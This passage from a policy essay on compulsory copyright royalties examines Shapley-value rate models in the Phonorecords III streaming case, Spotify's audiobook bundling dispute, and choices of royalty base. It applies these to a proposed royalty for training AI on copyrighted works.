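If either catalogue is enough, the developer adds the 10 in four of the six possible orders of arrival, so its Shapley value is 6.67. Each catalogue adds the 10 in one order and gets 1.67. If the developer needs both catalogues, the last party to arrive always adds the 10. Each party is last in two orders, so each gets 3.33.

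Gans (2018), in *Getting Pricing Right on Digital Music Copyright*, explains the Shapley value with gloves. Two people each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and a pair is worth $1. The Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove two-thirds of a dollar and the others a sixth each, the same proportions as in the table's middle column. The owners of the right gloves would get nothing if they undercut each other, but the Shapley value gives each a share because either right glove would be valuable if the other weren't there. Interchangeable newspapers or bloggers would likewise be paid something, even though competition between them might push their price to zero.

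The result also depends on who counts as a separate party. If the two catalogues bargain as one, only two parties remain, and each gets 5. Combining raises the catalogues' joint share from 3.33 to 5 if they are substitutes, but lowers it from 6.67 to 5 if the developer needs both.

### Song royalties for streaming

The largest test of this method in copyright is Phonorecords III, the Board's third case over song royalties, which covered streaming from 2018 to 2022. Under settlements from 2008 and 2012, the main rate that services such as Spotify paid for songs was 10.5 per cent of revenue. Record companies, which negotiate freely with these services, received 55 to 60 per cent.

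The settlements had different formulas for different kinds of service. Most services calculated a percentage of their revenue and a percentage of what they paid record companies (known in the industry as total content cost), then used the larger figure. For the main subscription services, the figure based on record company payments had a cap. Most services also owed a minimum amount per subscriber.

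The streaming services wanted to keep this structure, with a lower minimum or none. The publishers, who own or manage most songs, wanted the larger of a fee per play and a fee per subscriber. After a five-week hearing in 2017, two of the three judges rejected both proposals and relied mainly on Shapley models to set the rate (Copyright Royalty Board, *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords*, 2019). The case had begun under the older four-objective standard, and economists on both sides accepted the Shapley value as a measure of the fair return that standard required.

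### Three economists and their assumptions

Leslie Marx, who testified for the streaming services, built a model with a single service as the buyer. In her main version, one body owned all the recordings and songs. In an alternative, the recordings and the songs had separate owners. Richard Watt, who testified for the publishers, reworked her model with separate owners and three competing services.

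The games below simplify these models to show how the choice of parties affects the outcome. They leave out costs and other outlets such as satellite radio, and they treat recordings and songs as equally essential.

| Parties in the game | Music owners' share of 10 | Services' share of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of all music, one service | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Separate owners of recordings and songs, one service | 6.67 | 3.33 |
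| Separate owners, three rival services | 9.00 | 1.00 |

In the last game, a service adds value only if it joins after both owners and before the other services. One of the three services does so in one order out of ten, so together they receive an average of 1. Their share falls from half to a tenth, although listeners pay the same amount.

Marx said she had combined the services because publishers and record companies were highly concentrated, and she wanted to model a fair outcome without that market power. Watt and Joshua Gans, the publishers' other expert on the subject, objected that real services compete and that treating them as one inflated their share. But the judges pointed out that Watt had combined radio stations in a published article, and that Gans had combined buyers in an Australian case. The judges did not disqualify Marx's model for combining the services, but they rejected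 her combination of the music owners because the Shapley value already removes the advantage of an essential supplier who holds out until last.

The choice of data affected the result at least as much as the structure of the model. Shapley values divide profits, so the modeller must subtract each party's costs from revenue before dividing and then add them back to find the royalty. Only Warner published its costs in enough detail, so Marx extrapolated from Warner to the whole industry and estimated yearly costs of $424 million for the song owners and $2.6 billion for the record companies. For streaming, she used Spotify's 2015 accounts. Watt replied that these accounts were out of date for a growing company and that she had included some costs that did not belong. Both faults would reduce the profit left for music owners. Gans reworked the model with different data and testified that the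 change in data alone produced most of the increase in the owners' share.

Gans also made a simpler calculation of his own, which he called "Shapley-inspired". He assumed that song publishers and record companies should earn equal profits, because a stream needs both. Using a bank's profit forecasts, he worked out how much publishers would have to receive to match the record companies' profits. Record companies have higher costs, so they would still collect more, about $2.50 for every dollar paid for songs, compared with about $5.70 under the existing rates.

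The three economists agreed that the ratio of recording royalties to song royalties should fall, but disagreed on how. Marx's model cut recording royalties and left song royalties roughly unchanged. Watt's model gave recordings 37.9 per cent of revenue and songs 29.1 per cent, which would have almost tripled the song rate.

### How the majority reached 15.1 per cent

The two judges in the majority took the highest figure for total royalties in Marx's models and divided it by Gans's ratio. They gave Watt's ratio no weight because he had offered it only in rebuttal and nobody had adequately explained why it differed so much from Marx's even though both used her data.

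The decision redacts Marx's figure but gives the formula, in which the song rate is the total rate divided by one plus the ratio. A song rate of 15.1 per cent and a ratio of 2.5 imply total royalties of about 52.9 per cent of revenue. The recordings would get about 37.8 per cent of revenue.

The majority also tied the song royalty to what services paid record companies, because a percentage of revenue alone would hurt songwriters when a service cut its prices to win customers. Gans's ratio implied that services should pay 40 per cent as much for songs as for recordings. With recordings at 60 per cent of revenue, songs would have received 24 per cent. The judges thought the large record companies' market power had inflated their royalties, so they cut the 40 per cent to 26.2. By 2022, a service would owe the larger of 15.1 per cent of its revenue and 26.2 per cent of its payments to record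 companies, with no cap. It could then deduct what it had paid ASCAP, BMI and similar societies for performing the songs. The 15.1 per cent rate was 44 per cent above the old one, and the judges phased it in over five years.

The remaining difficulty was that the 15.1 per cent came from a model in which recordings earned far less than they did in reality, and the Board has no power over what record companies charge streaming services. Watt predicted that the recording rate would fall as the song rate rose, because services can pay only so much in total. He estimated that record companies were getting 95 cents of every dollar that songwriters lost because of the compulsory licence.

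*The Seesaw Effect* (Lichtman, 2024) describes the same mechanism in the other direction. If a streaming service will pay a dollar for all the rights in a song, and a regulator cuts the price of one right from 80 cents to 70, the owners of the unregulated rights can ask for 30 cents instead of 20. The majority relied on the price of recordings falling in response to its higher rates to protect the services. If recordings stayed at 60 per cent of revenue, the services would pay about 75.7 per cent of their revenue for music in 2022, compared with 70.5 per cent under the old rates.

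### Strickler's dissent

Judge Strickler dissented and would have kept the structure and rates of the 2012 settlement. He considered it a comparable deal because the same kinds of buyer and seller had negotiated it for the same rights and operated under it for years. He thought Marx's adjustment was unnecessary because the organisations that bargained had represented whole industries, so buyers' power had offset sellers' power.

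Nobody had proposed the majority's structure during the hearing. Google suggested a similar one, at lower rates, only after the evidence had closed, so no economist had tested it. Strickler calculated that if the record companies raised their royalties to 70 per cent of revenue, the song royalty would automatically rise to 18.34 per cent. He thought this gave private companies the power to set a public rate. The publishers had objected to Google's version because a record company that accepted shares in a streaming service in return for lower royalties would also reduce the songwriters' pay.

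He wrote that the see-saw was an assumption and that no witness could say whether it would happen. No record company executive testified, and Watt admitted that he had not considered the existing contracts between services and record companies until the judges asked him. Gans, on the same side as Watt, had suggested that services might raise their prices or pay out of profits.

Strickler also doubted that songs were as essential as recordings. He agreed with another economist, Gregory Leonard, that an artist choosing what to record has many songs to pick from. A particular song becomes indispensable only once the recording exists. The gap between song and recording royalties might therefore reflect differences in bargaining strength as well as regulation.

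### The appeal and the remand

The services appealed, as did the publishers and George Johnson, a songwriter who represented himself. In August 2020 the D.C. Circuit's *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* sent the case back because the Board had not given the parties fair notice of the new structure, explained why it rejected the 2012 settlement as a benchmark, or identified any authority for rewriting a definition after its initial decision. The definition concerned how much of the price counts as music revenue when a service sells streaming together with other products. None of these reasons was that the Shapley models were wrong.

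On remand, the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) kept the 15.1 per cent rate, the model's main surviving contribution, but put it into the structure of the 2012 settlement, with its caps. Suzanne Barnett, who had been chief judge in the original majority, dissented from the return to the old structure. According to Lichtman, the Board avoided ruling on the see-saw because the parties had not given it enough information.

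| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Case opens |
| March and April 2017 | Hearing |
| 1 January 2018 | Rate period begins |
| 27 January 2018 | Initial decision |
| February 2019 | Final decision published |
| August 2020 | Appeal court sends the case back |
| July 2022 | Judges rule on the remand |
| 31 December 2022 | Rate period ends |
| 10 August 2023 | Final rates published |

The final rates came seven and a half years after the case opened and more than seven months after the period they covered. Song owners received the lower, older rate while the remand was pending, according to MusicRow's *Copyright Royalty Board Upholds 15.1% Rate Increase, Reduces Some Protections*. The Board published the rates for 2023 to 2027 in December 2022, before the earlier period's rates were final. The MLC told publishers in its *August 2023 Member Updates* (2023) that the streaming services'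 six-month deadline ran from the final publication.

### What a model of training would need

A Shapley model for AI training would need the same kinds of figures as those used in Phonorecords III, with classes of works such as books, news and pictures in place of songs and recordings.

| Figure | Where it would come from | Can a rate setter observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | Its accounts | Yes, with power to order disclosure |
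| Developer's costs other than licences | Its accounts | Partly, since the same computers and staff serve many products |
| Earnings without a class of works | Models trained without that class | Loss of quality on a small scale, but not loss of earnings |
| Developer's fallback | Price of substitutes, chance of winning in court | Substitutes partly, the legal chance not at all |
| Owner's fallback | Other licences, customers kept by refusing | Licences yes, customers only by estimate |

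A developer's earnings without a given class of works are the hardest figure to estimate. Five classes make 32 possible combinations, counting the one with none, and a full Shapley calculation requires the value of each. A developer could train small models on every combination and compare their test scores. Doing this for single works would be far harder. Test scores also don't measure revenue, and nobody sells the same chatbot with and without news in its training data. Something like Pandora's steering experiment might help. The developer could give randomly chosen customers a model trained without one class and record whether they used it less or cancelled.

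Company accounts record a developer's costs, but the rate setter has to decide which ones count. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $10 billion running its current models and $8 billion developing the next one. The profit to share is $10 billion if the cost of the next model doesn't count and $2 billion if it does. In Phonorecords III, the streaming services reported losses. The judges blamed the losses on too many services competing for customers and refused to lower the song royalty to make the services profitable. A rate setter would have to make a similar judgment about a developer that sells below cost to gain customers.

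The rate setter must also choose when the imagined bargain takes place, and Leonard's point about songs matters even more here. A developer can leave out almost any publisher before training, but afterwards it cannot remove that publisher's books without retraining. Suppose the books add $4 million to profits, retraining would cost $100 million, and the publisher has nothing to lose by licensing. Nash bargaining gives a price of $2 million before training, and $52 million afterwards if the publisher could force the developer to retrain. India's plan would apply to models that already exist, so its committee would face this choice.

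Grouping the owners raises the problem on which Marx and Watt disagreed. Suppose a developer needs any nine of ten newspaper groups, and the deal is worth 10 in total. If the newspapers bargain separately, they get 8.18 between them, because the developer adds the value only when it arrives last or second to last, which happens in two-elevenths of the possible orders. If one collecting society bargains for all of them, it gets 5.

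### Who chooses the assumptions

Defenders of modelling can say that it at least exposes its assumptions. Anyone can see that Marx included one service in her model and Watt three, and can work out which side each choice favours. The choice to rely on a particular contract is harder to examine when its terms are secret. Gans makes the more basic argument that the Shapley value requires no assumptions about who makes the first offer or in what order the parties settle the issues, details that are usually unknown.

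Phonorecords III supports this defence only in part. The published decision explains the structure of each model but blacks out most of the inputs and results. Even the judges, who saw everything, could not tell why Marx and Watt got such different ratios from the same data. The judges then combined numbers from two incompatible models, one with a single streaming service and one with no services. There is a case for this, since Marx's figure concerned the split between services and music owners, and Gans's ratio concerned only the split between the owners. But no economist had defended the combination at the hearing.

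Critics can also say that exposing an assumption does little good if the parties pick it for the answer it gives. Both sides hire the modellers, and Watt and Gans attacked a technique each had used before. Benchmarks have the same weakness, as the fivefold spread between proposals in Web IV shows. A model does let the rate setter change one assumption and see how far the price moves, but only if the rate setter can run the model itself. According to Gans, Strickler complained in 2015 that the Board could evaluate only the proposals that participants put forward.

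A rate setter for AI training could reduce the problem by deciding who bargains in the model, when the bargain takes place and how costs are treated before either side submits figures. The experts would then argue about data, which cross-examination can test. But evidence would not settle how to group the owners, and in the newspaper example that choice moves their share from 50 to 82 per cent. A legislature that wanted a collecting society to bargain for all owners, or wanted each owner to count separately, would have to write that into the law.

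## How developers and rightsholders adapt to a set rate

Once a rate takes effect, developers look for the cheapest way to comply, and owners look for ways to earn the most from it. What they can do depends largely on the royalty base, the quantity to which the rate applies. If developers control that quantity, they can reduce it and pay much less than the rate setter intended, even if the rate setter worked out the right total.

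### What to charge on

A training royalty could be a percentage of revenue, a fee for each work, a fee for each word, or a fee for each use of the finished model. Suppose three organisations each train a model on the same 10 million works, which average 2,000 words. The first releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run free of charge, and people get 10 billion answers a year from it on their own computers. The second builds a chatbot into an office suite with $3.6 billion in annual revenue, and the chatbot gives 20 billion answers a year. The third is a bank whose staff get 500 million answers a year from an in-house tool. With invented rates, they would owe:

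| Rate | Free open-weight model | Chatbot in an office suite | Bank's in-house tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of revenue | Nothing | Up to $72 million a year, depending on how much of the price counts as payment for the chatbot | Nothing |
| $1 per work | $10 million, once | $10 million, once | $10 million, once |
| 0.05 cents per word | $10 million, once | $10 million, once | $10 million, once |
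| 0.1 cents per answer | $10 million a year, if anyone could count the answers | $20 million a year | $500,000 a year |

India's committee and Open Future both chose to base payments on revenue, which spares start-ups without customers. Developers also have no reason to leave out a blog or a small newspaper, because using an extra work doesn't raise their payment. But the bank and the organisation behind the free model owe nothing, although the bank may save a great deal with its tool and the free model competes with products whose developers do pay. Open Future accepts this for open models until somebody sells access to them. The bank could pay as if it had bought access from another company. Open Future seems to be considering something similar, since it lists the unit of use for "deemed model access" among its unsettled questions.

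A fee per work applies to all three, but a start-up pays as much as the largest company and pays before making a sale. At a dollar per work, developers would also leave out any work worth less than that to them, which would probably exclude most of the web. Owners would want a book of thirty chapters to count as thirty works, so the law would have to define a work.

A fee per word avoids that argument but pays more for a telephone directory than for a book of poems. Owners could have a chatbot write millions of words and put them online to collect the fee. A developer could pay for human writing once, train a model on it, and train later models on its output. Developers already train on a good deal of synthetic text.

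A fee per use rises with how much people rely on the model. Unlike a music play, which is of a known song, an answer from a language model doesn't identify the works that contributed to it. The definition of a use would also matter a great deal, because a software agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task.

### Spotify's audiobooks

The most expensive dispute over a royalty base in American music concerns Spotify. In November 2023 the company added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to Premium, its paid music plan, without raising the price. On 1 March 2024 it launched Audiobooks Access at $9.99 a month and began reporting Premium as a bundle of music and audiobooks to the MLC, the organization that collects song royalties.

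Under the royalty rules, a service divides the revenue from a bundle in proportion to what the parts cost separately. An individual Premium subscription cost $10.99, so the share that counted as music revenue became

10.99 / (10.99 + 9.99) = 52.4 per cent

Before March 2024, Spotify counted 100 per cent of Premium subscription revenue as music revenue, less some permitted deductions. According to the Mechanical Licensing Collective's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), music revenue then fell by about 40 per cent on the two-person plan and 37 per cent on the family plan. The complaint alleges that a principal purpose of Audiobooks Access was to establish its $9.99 price, and that Spotify launched it with almost no marketing.

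Fortune (2024) reported that the collective's original lawsuit relied on a Billboard estimate of the loss because the law bars the collective from disclosing royalty figures. The publishers' trade association has since given two estimates, which appear in Music Business Worldwide's *NMPA says Spotify 'bundling' move could cost music publishers $3.1bn through 2032* (2025). Spotify gave its own in its *Q2 2026 6K Filing* (2026). *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says* (Boles, 2026) cites an estimate from the entertainment newsletter The Ankler.

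| Estimate | Period | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | First year | Billboard |
| $230 million | First year | Publishers' association |
| €473 million (about $540 million) | March 2024 to June 2026 | Spotify, if a court held that Premium was not a bundle |
| $592 million | About two and a half years | The Ankler |
| More than $3.1 billion | Until 2032, if the rules stay the same | Publishers' association |

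Spotify's figure excludes penalties and interest, and the company says its direct deals with publishers would offset part of it. The figure is still higher than the $480 million the association gave in June 2026 for a similar period. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the cut was lawful, and much less about its size.

The collective sued in May 2024. Judge Analisa Torres in New York dismissed the case in January 2025 because the regulations define a bundle as any music subscription that comes with another product of more than token value, and do not mention price. She accepted that an ordinary customer would see Premium as two products for the price of one, but applied the definition as written.

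She later let the collective amend its complaint to dispute the $9.99. The collective argues that the price of Audiobooks Access cannot be the price of audiobooks alone, because the plan includes music. Spotify replied in October 2025 that rival audiobook services cost about $7.95 to $14.95, according to Boles. Music's share of an individual subscription would be 58 per cent at $7.95 and 42 per cent at $14.95. The collective points out that Spotify raised the individual plan's price by one dollar. If the audiobooks were worth that dollar, music's share would be about 92 per cent.

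Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* reports that on 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let the collective appeal early against the ruling that Premium is a bundle. She also struck out Spotify's defence that the collective had unfairly singled it out. The value of the audiobooks is still undecided.

The losses would probably have been larger if the royalty had depended on revenue alone. According to the collective's first complaint, Premium earned more than $5 billion a year in the United States. At a rate of about 15 per cent, cutting the music share by 37 to 48 per cent would cost songwriters roughly $280 million to $360 million a year, well above both first-year estimates. But part of the formula is based on payments to record companies, which limits the loss because Spotify could not lower those payments by revaluing its audiobooks. The minimum payment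 helps less, since it is only 33 cents a month for a bundle subscriber, compared with 60 cents for a music plan sold alone.

Publishers now want more of these backstops. For 2028 to 2032 they have asked the Board for the greatest of 20 per cent of revenue, 40 per cent of payments to record companies, $2.40 a month per subscriber, and 0.4 cents per play, according to Music Business Worldwide. For a $12 subscription and 600 plays a month, the revenue, subscriber and play amounts are all $2.40. The subscriber fee protects songwriters if the service cuts its price or bundles the music, and the fee per play protects them if people listen more.

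Some songwriters' advocates would go further and drop percentages. *Phonorecords V and the "39 Steps" Problem*, on the songwriters' blog The Trichordist, proposes a flat fee that rises over time, like the one for vinyl. The blog's *2027 Mechanical Royalty Rate Rises to 13.6 Cents* adds that such a fee does not depend on a platform's accounting. A flat fee would be harder on services whose users listen a lot. At 0.4 cents per play, someone who plays 3,000 songs a month would cost the service $12 for the songs, before it paid for the recordings.

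AI companies have more opportunity to bundle than Spotify had, because they already sell chatbots inside other products. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the personal version of its office suite in the United States and raised the price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. At the time, it sold a fuller version separately for $20 a month. Under the music rule, Copilot would account for 20/26.99, or 74 per cent, of the new price, and a 2 per cent royalty would be about 15 cents a month. A royalty on the $3 increase would be 6 cents. Microsoft could have reduced the 15 cents by lowering Copilot's separate price, and the 6 cents by waiting a year after adding Copilot to raise the suite's price.

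A floor per subscriber would limit this, but it would have to be low enough for products in which AI plays a small part. A developer will probably find a gap in any rule before the term ends. In a 2022 settlement, publishers agreed to the rates and bundle definition that Spotify used, and these last until the end of 2027.

### Training abroad

A developer can also avoid a royalty by training in another country, because copyright law applies country by country. Copying a novel in Texas, for example, does not infringe the novel's Australian copyright. This problem, known as leakage, already limits what Australia could charge.

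How much of the royalty developers can avoid depends on whether the law imposes it on those who train in the country or those who sell there, and on whether it applies to revenue from that country or from the whole world. At a rate of 2 per cent, a developer that earns $1 billion a year, $30 million of it in Australia, would owe $600,000 on its Australian revenue or $20 million on its worldwide revenue.

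| Who owes the royalty | Charged on | If it trains in Australia | If it trains abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who trains in Australia | Australian revenue | $0.6 million | Nothing |
| Anyone who trains in Australia | Worldwide revenue | $20 million | Nothing |
| Anyone who sells in Australia | Australian revenue | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Anyone who sells in Australia | Worldwide revenue | $20 million | $20 million |

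A royalty on worldwide revenue keeps a developer from lowering its payment by reporting income in another country. But if only developers that train locally must pay, it also gives them a much stronger reason to train elsewhere. Making the royalty a condition of selling in the country removes that reason, because a developer owes the same amount wherever it trains.

The last row has a different weakness. The developer would owe $20 million on Australian sales of $30 million and would probably stop selling there. The European Union could more easily charge this way, because a company with €500 million of its €2 billion revenue in the EU would owe €40 million, or 8 per cent of its EU revenue. But if ten jurisdictions each charged 2 per cent of worldwide revenue, the developer would owe 20 per cent, unless the jurisdictions agreed to credit one another's charges. Open Future's proposal avoids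 this by charging only on EU revenue.

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to a non-binding recital, this applies wherever the models were trained. Making a royalty a condition of sale would burden companies more and would meet stronger opposition from their home governments.

A royalty on sales of model access in the EU would still miss some revenue. If a Texas software company buys access to a model for $1 million, builds a legal research service on it and sells the service in France for $10 million, the model's developer has earned its $1 million in the United States. The royalty would apply to neither sale unless the law also covered products built on the model. That would bring back the bundling problem, because somebody would have to decide how much of the $10 million was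 payment for the model.

### The see-saw

Even a royalty that everyone has to pay may benefit someone other than the people the rate setter meant to help. The judges in Phonorecords III faced this possibility in Lichtman's see-saw argument. An on-demand streaming service needs five permissions for every song, and each is useless without the others. The government fixes the price of some, but every service has to buy at least one in an unregulated deal. A service will pay only so much for the whole set, so it can pay more for the unregulated permission when regulated prices fall and less when they rise.

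Lichtman applies this to the usual reasons for regulating music prices. A low rate meant to help a new technology ends up enriching the unregulated owners, and a rate meant to remove market power leaves those owners free to use theirs. Most of the savings in paperwork remain. The cost of renegotiating the unregulated deals even helps the regulator, because it slows the shift of money to the unregulated owners.

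How much of a regulated price cut goes to an unregulated seller depends on bargaining power. In Lichtman's example, a regulator cuts one price from 80 cents to 70, and the unregulated seller can ask for all 10 cents saved. Under Nash's rule, the service and the seller would split what is left of the service's dollar equally, so the seller's price would rise from 10 cents to 15 and the service would keep the other 5 cents of the saving. If many sellers offered interchangeable permissions, competition would hold their price at cost and the service would keep all 10 cents. The unregulated price therefore rises only when the buyer cannot easily replace the seller.

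For AI, suppliers of computing power are the first candidates to capture part of what developers save when royalties are set low. Nvidia makes most of the specialised chips that developers train on, and in recent years it has kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so it clearly has some power over price. But it sells worldwide, so a royalty set only in India or Australia would hardly change what developers can pay for chips. If royalties were very low in every large market, developers would have more money to bid for scarce chips, and Nvidia would get part of the saving. The link between royalties and other suppliers' prices is looser than in music, because a developer can buy fewer chips, whereas a streaming service can't play a song with only part of the permission it needs.

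Private data is closer to the music case, especially when one company owns both the regulated and the unregulated input. Open Future's proposed royalty would cover training on public articles but not retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up current articles to answer a question. If a developer would pay a newspaper group $10 million a year for both, the group can ask for up to $9 million for retrieval when its share of the royalty is $1 million, and up to $7 million when its share is $3 million. The rate therefore hardly matters to the group, but it matters much more to a novelist whose old books nobody needs to look up and who has nothing else to sell to the developer.

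The see-saw effect would be weaker here too, since a developer can train on a newspaper without offering news answers. Some developers also own large amounts of private data, such as posts on their social networks and conversations with their chatbots. A high royalty on publicly available works would make that data more valuable and give companies like Google and Meta an advantage over developers that have none.

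### A ceiling and a price that sticks

Spotify's recent deals show how owners can get around the ceiling that a set rate puts on voluntary agreements. Hypebot's *MLC Spotify lawsuit dismissed, bundled royalties unchanged* reports that Universal's publishing business signed a direct licence with its own bundle terms days before Torres dismissed the first complaint. Warner Chappell, Kobalt and Sony followed in 2025. David Israelite, head of the publishers' association, compared the deals to "a hostage exchange during a war". Spotify could have refused to pay any of these publishers more than the set rate for their songs. According to Boles, however, the association thinks most of the money pays for new rights, such as those to music videos and lyrics, which the compulsory licence does not cover.

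A publisher with no rights to sell beyond the compulsory licence earns the set rate or less. Record companies, for example, have long written contracts that pay performers only three-quarters of the set rate for songs they wrote themselves. A training royalty would probably divide owners in the same way. Those with current news, paywalled archives or clean, well-labelled files could sell them on top of the compulsory licence, and everyone else would get only the royalty.

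A set price can also last much longer than the reasons for it. The Trichordist's *Double Scale, Double Stat, Double Standard* traces the American song licence to fears in Congress that one company, Aeolian, would monopolise player-piano rolls. The two-cent royalty set in 1909 outlasted the player piano. Ruwe notes that Congress did not raise it until 1976, when it went to 2.75 cents. By then consumer prices had risen roughly sixfold, so a songwriter needed about twelve cents to buy what two cents had bought in 1909.

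A rate can stay frozen for years despite regular reviews. The royalty for songs on records stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022, and a proposed settlement would have kept it there for another five years. According to the Society of Composers & Lyricists, the settlement was mainly between the major record companies and music publishers affiliated with them. The Copyright Royalty Board rejected it in March 2022, largely because of this conflict of interest, and the rate rose to 12 cents with yearly adjustments for inflation. If publishers held shares in AI developers, a rate setter would have similar reasons to distrust settlements between them.

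A rate set as a percentage of revenue keeps up with inflation, but the existing percentage becomes the starting point for the next dispute. For 2023 to 2027, Spotify and Pandora first proposed that services pay 10.5 per cent of revenue for songs. They then settled on a rate that reaches 15.35 per cent in 2027, and Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora now want to keep that rate until 2032. Amazon, which asked for 10.54 per cent last time, has proposed 13.4 per cent. The publishers asked for 20 per cent both times. A first rate for AI training could likewise influence every later one, even though the committee would set it with the least evidence it will ever have.

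### When creators also sell to the public

Many creators compete for customers with AI systems trained on their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when a platform has to pay such creators for their data. The platform resembles a stock-photo site like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and also offers an image generator trained on them.

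In the model, customers' tastes lie along a line, with a creator at each end, and one creator's work is better than the other's. Customers consider quality, price and how far a work is from their taste. The AI can match every taste exactly, and its quality depends on the work of both creators. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for the AI's, and gives the creators a share of the sales of their work. A creator who earns less than it costs her to take part leaves and takes her data with her.

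For a worked example with invented figures, take 1,000 customers. The weaker creator's work is worth $6 to the customer closest to her taste and one cent less to each customer further along the line. The stronger creator's work starts at $9 and declines in the same way from the other end. The AI's work is worth $8 to everyone. Creators receive half the revenue from their own sales, and taking part costs the weaker one $250. In the second column the platform must also give creators half of the AI revenue, in equal parts. Solving the model's equations gives:

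| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $5.00 | $8.50 |
| Price of AI work | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 400 | 50 |
| AI sales | 500 | 950 |
| Weaker creator's income | $250 | $1,900 |
| Stronger creator's income | $1,000 | $2,112.50 |
| Platform's income | $5,250 | $4,012.50 |
| Customers' gain (value minus price) | $850 | $12.50 |
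| Total | $7,350 | $8,037.50 |

Without payment for data, the platform keeps $8 from each AI sale and only $2.50 from each sale of a creator's work, so it would like to raise the creators' price and push customers towards the AI. But if the price goes above $5, the weaker creator can no longer cover her $250 cost. When she leaves, the AI loses her data and becomes much less valuable, so the platform keeps the price low enough to preserve her 100 sales.

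Once the platform has to pay for data, the weaker creator's share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her on the platform. The platform can then let her sales fall to nothing and raise the price to $8.50, at which 50 customers still buy from the stronger creator. The AI takes almost the whole market, though it is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators earn more. The total gain to all parties also rises, because the AI's work suits most customers better than a distant creator's does. But customers lose nearly all their gain, because the platform charges them exactly what the AI's work is worth to them.

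The model depends on one platform both selling the creators' work and owning the AI. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, so paying novelists would give it no new way to reduce their sales. The creators' threat to withdraw data must also be credible. Luo and colleagues consider a licence that expires or a flow of new work that stops, but an AI model that has already learned from a picture keeps working after the photographer leaves. Under a compulsory licence like India's, owners could not withdraw their work, so the platform would have no reason to protect the weaker creator's sales even if it paid her nothing. A royalty would then be a clear gain for her.

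The harm to customers also depends on the platform having no close competitor, because two similar image generators would undercut each other's prices and leave customers some of the benefit. In the model, creators cannot choose how much new work to make, but a photographer who earns $1,900 for old pictures and sells none might stop taking new ones, and the AI would gradually run short of new material.

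Changing other assumptions alters the result less. Luo and colleagues find that AI still displaces the weaker creator when customers must put moderate effort into writing prompts, although some customers return to human work if the effort is great enough. AI also displaces her when her data adds little to the AI's quality, as long as the two creators share the money equally. If payments depend on how much each creator's data improves the AI, hers may not cover her costs, and she leaves the platform.

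## Who can afford to argue for a rate

A rate setter learns how creators and developers would respond to a price mostly from the parties that argue before it, and arguing is expensive. In Web IV, the case that set internet radio rates for 2016 to 2020, the judges heard 47 witnesses, 16 of them experts, between 27 April and 3 June 2015. Strickler reports that they admitted 660 exhibits with more than 12,000 pages. The parties then filed proposed findings, replied to each other's, and returned for closing arguments. If each expert billed 500 hours at $1,000 an hour (invented but not extravagant figures), the experts alone would have cost $8 million.

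Under the arbitration panels that preceded the Board, the parties to a rate case also had to pay the arbitrators. Peters put the arbitrators' fees at $200 to $400 an hour. *The Copyright Royalty Arbitration Panel Structure and Process* (Rich, 2002) reports that the arbitrators on the first internet radio panel cost more than $1.2 million, and that the case involved 41 days of hearings, 75 witnesses and a transcript of nearly 15,000 pages. Rich represented broadcasters and webcasters and wanted to move the cases to federal court. Peters wanted a different remedy, but she too said that some parties could not afford to take part.

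Congress removed the arbitrators' fees when it created the Board, whose judges draw government salaries. A party pays $150 to enter a case, plus the cost of its own lawyers, economists and document searches. Going to court is no cheaper. ASCAP told Congress in 2015 that it and the music users on the other side had together spent well over $100 million on cases over license fees in New York. The New York Times reported spending $10.8 million in 2024 on its lawsuit over AI training.

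### What each party stands to gain

A royalty that brings in $1 billion a year brings in $5 billion over a five-year term, so a 10 per cent change in the rate changes the total by $500 million. That change is worth $100 million to a group of owners entitled to 20 per cent of the money, and $500,000 to a publisher entitled to 0.1 per cent.

No party can be sure of moving the rate. If good evidence raises the chance of a 10 per cent change by 20 percentage points, a party should spend at most a fifth of what the change is worth to it.

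| Party | Share of the royalties | Value of a 10 per cent change | Most it should spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Pays 40 per cent | $200 million | $40 million |
| Large group of owners | Receives 20 per cent | $100 million | $20 million |
| Medium-sized publisher | Receives 0.1 per cent | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Illustrator | Receives one part in 100 million | $5 | $1 |

The publisher could pay for a few weeks of an economist's time. The illustrator should not even pay the filing fee, which makes sense only for an owner who expects at least $7,500 in royalties over the five years.

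Two hundred publishers of that size have as much at stake as the large group and could together spend $20 million. But each would get the higher rate whether or not it contributed, so each has reason to leave the cost to the others. Rich saw the same problem among users, where the few companies that felt compelled to fight paid for whole industries. Companies that could not afford to join had to rely on others' evidence or accept whatever terms the owners offered.

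Owners of recordings have largely solved the problem of paying for rate cases. The law lets SoundExchange deduct the cost from the royalties it collects, so every record company and performer contributes. Songwriters depend on associations that their members fund voluntarily. While the 9.1-cent rate was in force, one songwriters' group, Music Creators North America, told the Board that it couldn't afford to appear as a party and asked the judges to hear it anyway.

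Small owners don't always need their own lawyer, because when a large publisher wins a higher rate for songs, every owner gets it. But small owners can't rely on large owners who want something different.

### Evidence that nobody brings

The evidence a rate setter sees also depends on who appears before it. In the first internet radio case, the record companies relied on 26 licences they had signed with webcasters. The panel wanted to hear from those webcasters but had no power to summon them. Rich recalls that it invited them and most stayed away. The panel gave little weight to 25 of the licences and based its rate on the remaining one, with Yahoo, a company very different from the small stations the rate would bind.

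The Board can compel witnesses to testify, but the judges depend on the parties to tell them whom to call and what to ask. A newcomer has to file its whole case before it sees anyone else's documents, while a party that took part five years earlier at least knows what the other side's contracts tend to contain.

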